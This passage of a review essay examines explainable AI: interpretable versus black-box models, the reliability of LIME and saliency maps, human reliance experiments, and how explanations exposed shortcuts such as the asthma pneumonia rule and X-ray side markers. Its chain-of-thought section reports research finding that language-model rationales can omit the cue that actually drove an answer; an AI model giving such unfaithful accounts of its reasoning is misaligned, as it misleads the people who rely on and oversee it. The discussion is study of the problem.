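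One objection is that most of Rudin's examples come from tables, where each column, such as income or age, already means something and can go straight into a rule. Individual pixels can't be used that way. For photographs, she describes a network that compares parts of a bird with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on, but it is only partly readable, because a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Nobody has an interpretable model that can write an essay or answer open-ended questions as well as a large language model.

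Rudin allows that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she had not come across one. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes much the same position. Accordingly, Rudin's proposed law would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would make companies report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Both rules are sensible for loans and bail. But for tasks with no interpretable alternative, they leave the black box in place, and the choice is then between an imperfect explanation and none.

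### Ghassemi's argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* in 2021. Their target is the explanation of a single patient's result:

1. A doctor who sees such an explanation has to judge whether it makes sense.
2. The explanation may show what influenced the output, but this doesn't show that the output is correct.
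3. The doctor usually can't check whether the influence was medically relevant either, and falls back on intuition.
4. Current methods therefore can't justify accepting the result for this patient, although they may help to describe how a model behaves across many patients.
5. Evidence that the system works can justify accepting its results, so hospitals should rely on thorough validation.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) disagree with the conclusion but illustrate the problem well in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. Suppose a heat map highlights a kidney. The doctor sees a kidney, but the model may have responded to something else in the same patch, and the doctor could not tell from the map.

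If even a perfect explanation is no evidence that the answer is right, better explanation methods won't help. As Hatherley and colleagues note, the gap between explaining an answer and justifying it affects explanations in general, so it also affects Rudin's interpretable models. The bank's three-point scoring rule shows exactly why it rejected the applicant, but he might have repaid the loan.

*To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on AI for clinical decision support, reports the view that doctors care more about having accurate, validated systems than about understanding how they work. Medicine already uses some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that they are effective.

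Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mainly to images. In a health record, they say, each input has a clear meaning, so a doctor who learns that a prediction rested on body mass index and blood glucose may be able to tell whether that is reasonable. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can have both. They add that trials are slow and expensive and their patients are often unrepresentative, and that explanations could help developers reject implausible models before a trial begins. They answer the point about drugs by noting that hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because somebody has to recognise when a complicated device is going wrong.

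The reply about trials is the strongest of these. It fits Caruana's pneumonia data, where testing on held-out patients could not expose the misleading asthma pattern. "Thorough" validation has to include patients whose care or circumstances differ from those in the training data, and testers have to suspect a problem before they know which differences to look for.

Validation also doesn't help a doctor identify the patients a system gets wrong. If it shows that the system is right for 90% of patients, she knows only that it is probably right about this one. An explanation would be valuable if it helped her pick out the other 10%. Ghassemi and colleagues think current methods don't do this. Cinà and colleagues think they sometimes do, when the doctor can compare the explanation with test results and other knowledge of the patient.

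Philosophers of medicine are also divided. Hatherley and colleagues would keep post hoc explanations and add information about a system's reliability, training data and designers. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers building interpretable models more promising than explaining opaque ones or relying on their track record.

### Tests of attributions

Rudin's argument shows at most that explanations are sometimes wrong, so the important question is how often and how badly. According to Hatherley and colleagues, critics hold that a post hoc explanation matches the model only by chance. This is clearly an exaggeration for LIME, because LIME fits its weights to the model's outputs and recovered more than 90% of the words that simple models had used. Its explanations of more complicated models are less dependable.

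One reason is that LIME's altered copies are random, so each weight has some error. Suppose LIME lists the three most important features of a case, and with unlimited copies the third and fourth would have weights of 0.20 and 0.19. If sampling shifts each estimate by about 0.03, either feature may make the list. Making more copies reduces this problem.

LIME's explanation also depends on the neighbourhood it chooses, and making more copies doesn't change that. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone under 25 and otherwise considers only income, and the applicant is 40. If LIME varies the age in its copies between 35 and 45, age never makes a difference and gets a weight of zero. If it varies the age between 18 and 70, some copies are under 25 and age gets a substantial weight. Both explanations describe the model correctly over the range they cover, but the loan officer sees only one and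 is unlikely to know its range.

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) demonstrated both effects using artificial data with eight features. The first three divided the cases into six regions, and in each region a particular set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on this data, ran LIME 100 times on one case from each region, and recorded the top three features each time.

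Different runs of LIME selected different features. LIME also tended to choose the features that separated the regions, even where others mattered locally. When the team made the neighbourhood ten times narrower for one case, LIME picked out the right local features. This is evidence that the forest had learned the local pattern and that LIME had missed it with the wider neighbourhood. But the team could recognise the better setting only because they had made the data themselves and knew which features mattered locally, which someone explaining a real model would not know.

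Zhang and colleagues also report a success that illustrates Rudin's complaint. They had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk ratings and explained the forest with LIME. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age, for both defendants they examined. They called these explanations trustworthy and inferred that COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. But COMPAS could produce the same ratings from criminal record and age without using race, so even a stable explanation of the forest can't show which features COMPAS uses.

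In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights, which store everything it has learned, with random numbers. A heat map that describes the network's reasoning should then change completely, but some kinds barely changed. In Hatherley and colleagues' summary, the methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

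A possible reason is that these maps tend to highlight edges, as Rudin remarks. A map that traces the outline of a dog looks sensible to a person whatever the network is doing, as would the output of an edge-detecting filter. The check can show that a method is bad, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is good, because a map can change when the weights do and still be wrong about which parts of the picture mattered.

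Medical heat maps also did poorly when researchers tested how well they locate disease on chest X-rays. According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, maps from several methods were consistently worse at this than radiologists. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, is quoted in The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark* as saying that the maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The team suspected that low resolution was partly responsible. The maps had 14 × 14 cells and the X-rays about 2,000 × 2,000 pixels, so each cell covered a square roughly 140 pixels wide. This test does not measure faithfulness directly, though. If a network reaches the right diagnosis using the wrong part of the image, a faithful map will highlight that part instead of the disease.

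*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a recent review, still lists instability and limited faithfulness among the main weaknesses of explanation methods. Developers can also manipulate explanations to hide what information a model uses, which Cinà and colleagues accept is a weakness.

### Chain-of-thought explanations

One of Rudin's objections doesn't apply to a language model's chain-of-thought explanations, because the same model writes both the answer and the explanation, with no second model imitating the first. But the written steps may still omit whatever determined the answer.

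Researchers can test this by adding a cue to a question. For example, they might ask a multiple-choice question with and without a note that a professor favours option B. If the model reliably switches to B when the note is present, the note caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. An explanation that gives only the merits of B may be persuasive, but it leaves out the reason the model switched.

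*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites research by Turpin as evidence that chain-of-thought explanations may not give the actual reasons for a model's predictions, and are often misleading about how it reached its decision. This failure is harder to notice than an unstable list of features. Someone who runs LIME twice can see that the two lists differ, but a fluent explanation that omits the cue behind a prediction contains no sign that anything is missing.

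The bank could test a language model's loan rationales in the same way, by changing only the applicant's postcode and, if the recommendation changes, checking whether the rationale mentions the postcode. The test works only for cues that somebody thinks to vary. Even a rationale that mentions the postcode may be incomplete, because the model may have used other information that nobody varied.

### Whether people do better with a model they can read

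With an interpretable model, the bank would not have to worry about faithfulness, but the loan officer would not necessarily make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined this in four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of New York had sold for, with help from a model. The simpler version of the model used two features:

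price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model therefore predicted a price of $840,000 for an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet. Another version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Four groups of participants saw predictions from either the two-feature or the eight-feature version, with the model's weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. On the ordinary apartments, the predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, were the same for the four groups with a model, so only the presentation differed.

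In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then evaluated twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

Seeing the model did help people predict its output when the model was simple. The group that saw two weights guessed most accurately, but the group that saw eight did worst, behind even those who saw none.

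Seeing the simple model did not help people follow it appropriately. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's prediction. Yet those who saw the simple model stayed no closer to their model's predictions than those who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant when the team repeated the experiment.

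The last two apartments were a test of whether people would correct large errors. One was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The simple model valued it at $1,516,000, of which $1,050,000 was for the bathrooms. All the groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, and people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated figure than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the simple model predicted $1,190,000. People with a model again did worse than people without one. Those who saw the weights made the least accurate estimates, although they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

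The team then tried to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did visible weights make people correct the invented apartment's price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant effect with it |

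The third experiment also measured how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and ends at $900,000 has moved halfway. People with the simple visible model moved no further than people with the hidden eight-feature one. Labelling the hidden model's predictions as a human expert's made no difference either.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible weights overloaded people, who then failed to notice that an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms is unusual. The fourth experiment supports this, because a line of text pointing out the odd combination removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. In the third experiment, looking at each apartment before seeing the model may have had a similar effect.

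These results count against one of Rudin's claims. She argues that if COMPAS were transparent, a judge could see that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime and allow for that. People who saw the two-feature model could also see that it left out the number of bedrooms, but they corrected its mistake less than people who saw only its prediction. However, the participants were not experts and had little at stake. A judge who used the same three rules every day would learn what they leave out better than anyone could from twelve apartments. The experiments also compared visible models with hidden ones, so they provide no evidence that a post hoc explanation would have worked better.

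The study gives fairly good support to Rudin's other claim, that people can find faults more easily in a model they can read. The researchers needed apartments that the model would badly overprice. They could see from its weights that it put far too much value on extra bathrooms, and they write that this would have been harder to work out with a black box.

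## The view that explanations help when the user can check the answer

People who saw the two-feature apartment model could work out exactly how it had reached $1,190,000 for the apartment that had sold for $649,000, but this did not tell them what the apartment was worth. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) think most explanations fail for this reason. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user check whether the AI's answer is correct.

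They agree with Ghassemi that knowing what influenced an output doesn't show that the output is right, but they think some explanations do show it. Their argument concerns people who decide individual cases, and they accept that developers may need a different kind of explanation.

### Mazes and loans

Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and it answers yes. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI also draws its route, she can check whether the line crosses a wall. Finding a route can take a long time because most turnings lead nowhere, but checking one only requires following it from start to finish. Fok and Weld compare this to the NP-complete problems of computer science, whose solutions are generally slow to find and quick to check. If the line crosses a wall, the AI's route is wrong, but its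 answer may still be right because the maze may have another route.

Someone who can check an AI's answers can benefit from it even if most of them are wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels 80% of pictures correctly on her own, and an AI that is right only 10% of the time but whose explanations always show whether it is right. If she accepts its right answers and labels the other pictures herself, she gets 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82% right. They call it complementary performance when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

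Lists of important features rarely make such a check possible. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a film review praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the praise. The praise is a plausible reason for the wrong label, and the user will discover the mistake only by reading the rest of the review. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and a user who notices may reject the answer. But if someone asks where Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the user can check the answer by reading that sentence. Both explanations are highlighted text, so the type of explanation doesn't determine whether it is useful.

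On this view, it matters little whether an explanation of a single decision is faithful to how the AI made it. An AI could pick the exit without tracing routes and draw a route afterwards. The route would misrepresent how the AI reached its answer, but the user could check it just as easily. Rudin's main objection to post hoc explanations, that they can be unfaithful, is therefore much weaker for tasks like this one.

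If an explanation says a loan applicant missed two payments, the loan officer can check whether he really did, and might catch a data-entry error that way. But she can't check whether he will repay, because that depends on future events, such as whether he keeps his job. Fok and Weld classify lending and predicting reoffending as tasks that may have no verifiable answer. If they are right, no improvement in explanation methods will help the officer much in judging whether the applicant will repay.

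Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. By their classification, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in only five, and all five showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, 21 did not show it. In the remaining three, people with explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld also cite experiments by the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis on groups solving mathematical problems. A group needed only one member who had the right answer and could demonstrate it to the others.

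The pattern in the table is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. Two of the five successes also involved interactive explanations, so they differed from the other cases in more than being checkable.

### What checking costs

An explanation that people can check helps only if they check it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not necessarily consciously. Accepting the AI's answer takes no effort, solving the task alone may take a lot, and checking an explanation falls in between. Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance when checking is much easier than solving and a correct answer is worth the effort of checking.

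Suppose an AI is wrong a fifth of the time and the user earns 50 cents for each correct answer. A check that lets the user correct every error is then worth an average of 10 cents per question. If a correct answer earns one cent, the same check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would spend a minute on it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains many of the earlier failures. Reading an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question, for example, takes about as much effort as reading the passage. They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people in total, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

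In the first experiment, 340 people saw either the AI's answer alone or the answer with the route drawn on the maze. The mazes were small (10 × 10 squares), medium (25 × 25) or large (50 × 50). Drawn routes reduced overreliance in the large mazes but made no clear difference in the small and medium ones. The estimated reduction, in units of a statistical model rather than percentage points, was 1.74 in the large mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 in the medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08). The results did not support the team's prediction of a reduction in the medium mazes too. Accuracy also rose in the large mazes, although the team had not planned to test this.

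The second experiment gave another 170 people the route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". The words contain the same information as the line, but the reader has to trace them onto the maze. People with written routes accepted more wrong answers than people with drawn ones, in both medium and large mazes. They also did no better than people who saw only the AI's answer, so an explanation can contain everything needed to check an answer and still make no difference.

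The team then tried to make errors as obvious as possible. Fifteen people saw large mazes in which the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to follow an AI when they know it is wrong. This is a reasonable conclusion about people, but few real systems could offer such an explanation, because software that could recognise the illegal step would not have recommended that exit.

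In the fourth experiment, 114 participants earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the pay was higher, and drawn routes still reduced overreliance.

The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Each of 76 people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which the person liked both options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but the preferences match the effects on overreliance.

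This is good evidence that effort and reward affect whether people use explanations when solving mazes. But mazes have definite answers, and the simulated AI's explanations always showed exactly where it had gone wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know whether the results extend to tasks without a clear answer or to high-stakes decisions. High stakes raise the benefit of checking, but professionals may also have less time to check. The team cites a study of clinicians who had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked for evidence of clinical validation instead, much as Ghassemi recommends.

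### Puzzles and logic questions

Cohen and colleagues used real models in their 2026 experiments. In the puzzle experiment with 27 people, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model, wrote the rationales, and a smaller network trained on such puzzles produced the heat maps.

The team looked separately at 206 cases in which people had first disagreed with the AI. Where the AI was wrong, 33.7% of people's answers were correct before the explanation and 33.7% after it. Where the AI was right, the share correct fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. The explanations did not help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, although a sample of 27 could easily miss a modest effect.

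A second puzzle experiment assigned 100 people to five groups of 20. Each person attempted ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six of them. People without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences among them. Error recovery ranged from 16.2% with written rationales to 37.5% with the AI's probability for each option.

The difference was not statistically significant (p = .055), though it looks large. If the type of support had no effect, chance would produce a spread at least this wide about one time in 18. The groups also differed in which model supplied the answers, and the team chose the puzzles for each group separately, so even a significant result would have been hard to attribute to the explanations.

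The logic experiment had a much clearer result. Four groups of 20 people each answered ten questions from the law school admission test, which the team chose so that ChatGPT-5 got six right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
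| ChatGPT-5's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People were 24 points more accurate with ChatGPT-5's explanations than with the answer alone. Of that gain, 16 points came from following more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. People with these explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which would have scored 60% on its own. This result is better than the used-car experiment's, where written explanations seemed only to make people agree with the AI more often. But people still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

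The figures for error recovery come from only 80 wrong answers per group. People corrected 38 with ChatGPT-5's explanations and 22 without them. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error recovery, which may be a copying error, so it is unclear how reliable the difference in recovery is. No group worked without AI, and all the participants were science and engineering students.

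Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped more with logic because the questions and explanations were both in words. A reader can compare a sentence about an argument directly with the argument, but has to translate a sentence about a visual puzzle back into shapes. This fits well with the view that explanations help when they reduce the effort of checking, since a written rationale for a visual puzzle, like a written route through a maze, is hard to check against the picture. But the two tasks also differed in the models used and probably in the quality of the explanations, and the team says it cannot separate these causes.

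Well-written explanations from a language model don't always help either. In an exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 24 of the 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations, and lower in two groups that saw explanations of varying persuasiveness.

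### Evidence, track records and committing first

If checking is what matters, giving people evidence to check the AI's answer against may be better than explaining the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026), with 208 people and an AI that judged whether factual claims were true. Each person saw eight claims, half of which the AI had judged correctly, and chose whether to use its verdict or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based each verdict on. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw neither.

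Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. Most people in earlier studies didn't click on links to outside sources, so putting the documents on the same screen may have led more people to open them. Explanations partly replaced the documents. People without an explanation opened every document 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

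The explanations had no significant effect on reliance. People accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with verdict explanations, 32.1% with uncertainty explanations and 35.5% with neither. Warren and colleagues think access to the evidence made up for the differences between explanations. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. The setting also encouraged careful reading, because the instructions described the documents as reasonably reliable and people had up to five minutes per claim.

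Evidence of this kind doesn't exist for a prediction about the future, but there is a record of the AI's past performance. A bank could tell the officer how often the model had been right about similar applicants. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, this would give her some idea of which recommendations to doubt.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested such a display with 272 people, who guessed whether Californians earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in 80% of cases. To find out where it tended to fail, the team trained a decision tree to predict its mistakes. The tree sorted the Californians into groups of similar cases. Some participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group beside each prediction. Others saw the AI's confidence, were told only its overall accuracy, saw only its predictions or had no AI.

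Behzad and colleagues report that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions. Both confidence scores and records on similar cases helped people judge when to follow the AI, and the records seemed slightly better. But *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that stating the overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all". The results in both papers favour records on similar cases, so that finding is more secure.

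The 2026 paper also reports that the record helped most when the AI was wrong but confident. This is puzzling because the team had chosen the cases so that whenever the confidence score was above 80%, the record was too. The record was therefore also misleading in those cases, though perhaps less so.

A related approach is to describe in words how an AI behaves on particular kinds of cases. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), such descriptions raised accuracy in some tasks but didn't raise overall accuracy in a task that used satellite images. Some of the gain came from people relying more on the AI in cases the descriptions didn't cover.

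Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

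When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the wrong ingredient it had named 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. Across the other three designs, these figures were 48% and 27%. That is a large improvement, but people working without AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. The three designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer first works better than waiting.

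The designs did not raise accuracy over all the questions either. People identified the right ingredient 57% of the time with them and 56% without. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to such designs also making people follow right answers less often. The designs are therefore most useful where following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. Everyone with AI help also saw explanations, so the experiment measures the effect of delaying the advice, not of explaining it.

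Buçinca and colleagues stress that people liked the more effective designs less. On five-point scales, average willingness to use the system fell from 3.78 to 3.62 and trust fell from 3.91 to 3.72, but neither difference was significant. Perceived complexity did rise significantly, from 2.64 to 2.95. Satisfaction therefore fell fairly little in this experiment, though the drop might matter more to someone who had to wait 30 seconds for every case at work. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more from these designs. When the AI was wrong, their success rate on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement, rose from 2% to 11%. For other people it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

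### Whether the account can be tested

Fok and Weld say that an explanation can be more or less checkable, depending on the user, the task and the presentation. This is probably true, but it makes the account hard to refute. If an explanation helps, a defender can say that users were able to check it, and if it doesn't, that checking was too difficult.

Some of the evidence shows this problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that drawn routes failed to help in medium mazes because those mazes weren't hard enough. Before the maze studies, they registered plans for two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They stopped early because they saw no large effect, and they now think that even five paragraphs were too easy to skim. Yet Fok and Weld's table includes an experiment with Wikipedia questions among the five successes.

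Fok and Weld's table classifies explanations of law school admission logic questions as not allowing verification, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that such explanations were too complicated to help. Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit from ChatGPT-5's explanations of logic questions, which seems to conflict with the view that explanations help when users can check the answer. ChatGPT-5's explanations may have been easier to check than the older ones, but the experiment did not measure this.

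Researchers could avoid the problem by measuring how checkable an explanation is before they test whether it helps. They could pay one group to use the explanations to judge whether the AI's answers are right, and record how long this takes and how often the group succeeds. Another group could solve the same tasks without the AI. The explanations that make checking fastest and most reliable, relative to solving the task, should then produce the most error recovery among new users who aren't told to check. If they don't, the account is wrong or at least badly incomplete.

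Fok and Weld also make a prediction about a maze with three exits, where the user must decide which exit is closest to the start. The AI recommends an exit and draws the route to it. The user can see that the route is legal, but not whether another exit is closer. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation will not produce complementary performance, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three exits will. If one route helped as much as three, that would be evidence against their prediction. The logic experiment resembles the version with three routes, because the team asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options and showed its comments unedited. But no group saw only the comment on the recommended option, so the experiment cannot show whether the comparison was what helped.

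## Whether explanations help developers and auditors find faults

Developers and auditors are better placed than the loan officer to benefit from explanations because they can look at many cases, change an input and rerun the model, and correct the model. An explanation can help them even if it isn't always faithful, because it only has to give them an idea they can test. Researchers have used explanations to find several serious faults, although they seldom relied on explanations alone.

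### Asthma and pneumonia

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia came from a large American project in the mid-1990s. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the project compared several ways of predicting which patients would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.) A less accurate system made of readable rules learned the asthma rule, and the researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data.

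The researchers knew how to fix the asthma pattern, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but they rejected the neural networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home too. The project chose logistic regression, in which anyone could see and change the weight on asthma.

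Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a more flexible kind of interpretable model:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model had 56 of these terms, and a doctor could view each one as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest and the 0.843 of logistic regression.

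The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. Developers can delete such a term or redraw it by hand, and the other graphs don't change because the terms are added together. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but say this needs investigation. Another graph led them to discover that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Heart rates in that range were apparently all recorded as 0, meaning normal.

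This is good evidence that reading a model can reveal faults nobody was looking for. However, all these discoveries came from interpretable models and needed readers who knew some medicine. The later team also already knew about asthma, which probably made the chest-pain pattern easier to recognise.

Data from the same hospitals can't show whether the repair helped. Removing the asthma term would probably make predictions for their patients slightly worse, since the asthmatic patients did survive more often. Caruana (2022) remarks in the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer and needs repair only before it guides treatment. Whether the asthma pattern is a fault therefore depends on how people will use the model, and no explanation of the model can show that.

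### A tag on horse photographs

Post hoc explanations have also revealed unsuspected faults. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type based on "Fisher vectors". Both were very accurate on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The team explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and works backwards, dividing it among the parts that contributed, until every pixel has a score. The scores add up to the output:

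*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_d = *f*(*x*)

For example, if a classifier gives a photograph 10 points for "horse" and the scores of the pixels in one corner add up to 7, the method attributes 70% of the output to that corner.

The neural network's heat maps for horse photographs highlighted the horse and rider. The older classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Few people look through a collection this large, and the tag had gone unnoticed.

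Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older classifier's predictions but made almost no difference to the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The heat maps were useful because they suggested what to edit, but the test doesn't depend on whether they are faithful.

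Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

The neural network had a fault of its own, which the team missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it by using software to group similar maps. For some aeroplane photographs, the network was relying on the borders. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs to fit, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

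The aeroplane case shows that post hoc explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspects, even one that people have already overlooked in the same explanations. But the researchers were experts on the method and chose their examples to show what it could do, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it misses a fault.

### Marks on Covid-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, even one unrelated to the disease, would therefore help a network tell positive X-rays from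 negative ones.

The researchers discovered the problem through an ordinary test, in which the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Performance was no better with simpler models or with stricter labels that counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid-19.

Heat maps then suggested where the problem was. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also frequently highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The team also trained a generative network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones and the reverse. It changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but often also added or removed the side markers.

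The team again confirmed this by editing the images. When they swapped side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of Covid-19 for each image moved towards the class in which its new marker style was common. Swapping the markers changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size.

In this case, testing detected the fault and explanations helped to locate it. DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at a new hospital can also miss a fault, because some shortcuts work in both places. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if more men than women had Covid-19 at both hospitals, a network that relied on sex would do fairly well at both. They conclude that explanations should be required before clinical use. They recommend better data and more clinically relevant labels as the remedy, but present no repaired network,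 so the study is better evidence that explanations help to find errors than that they reduce them.

Developers and auditors can sometimes find such faults without explaining a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes software "detectives" that each test a dataset for one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one popular Covid-19 dataset and none in three that medical professionals had curated. This method can find only shortcuts that somebody has thought to test for.

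### Faults that the tester does not suspect

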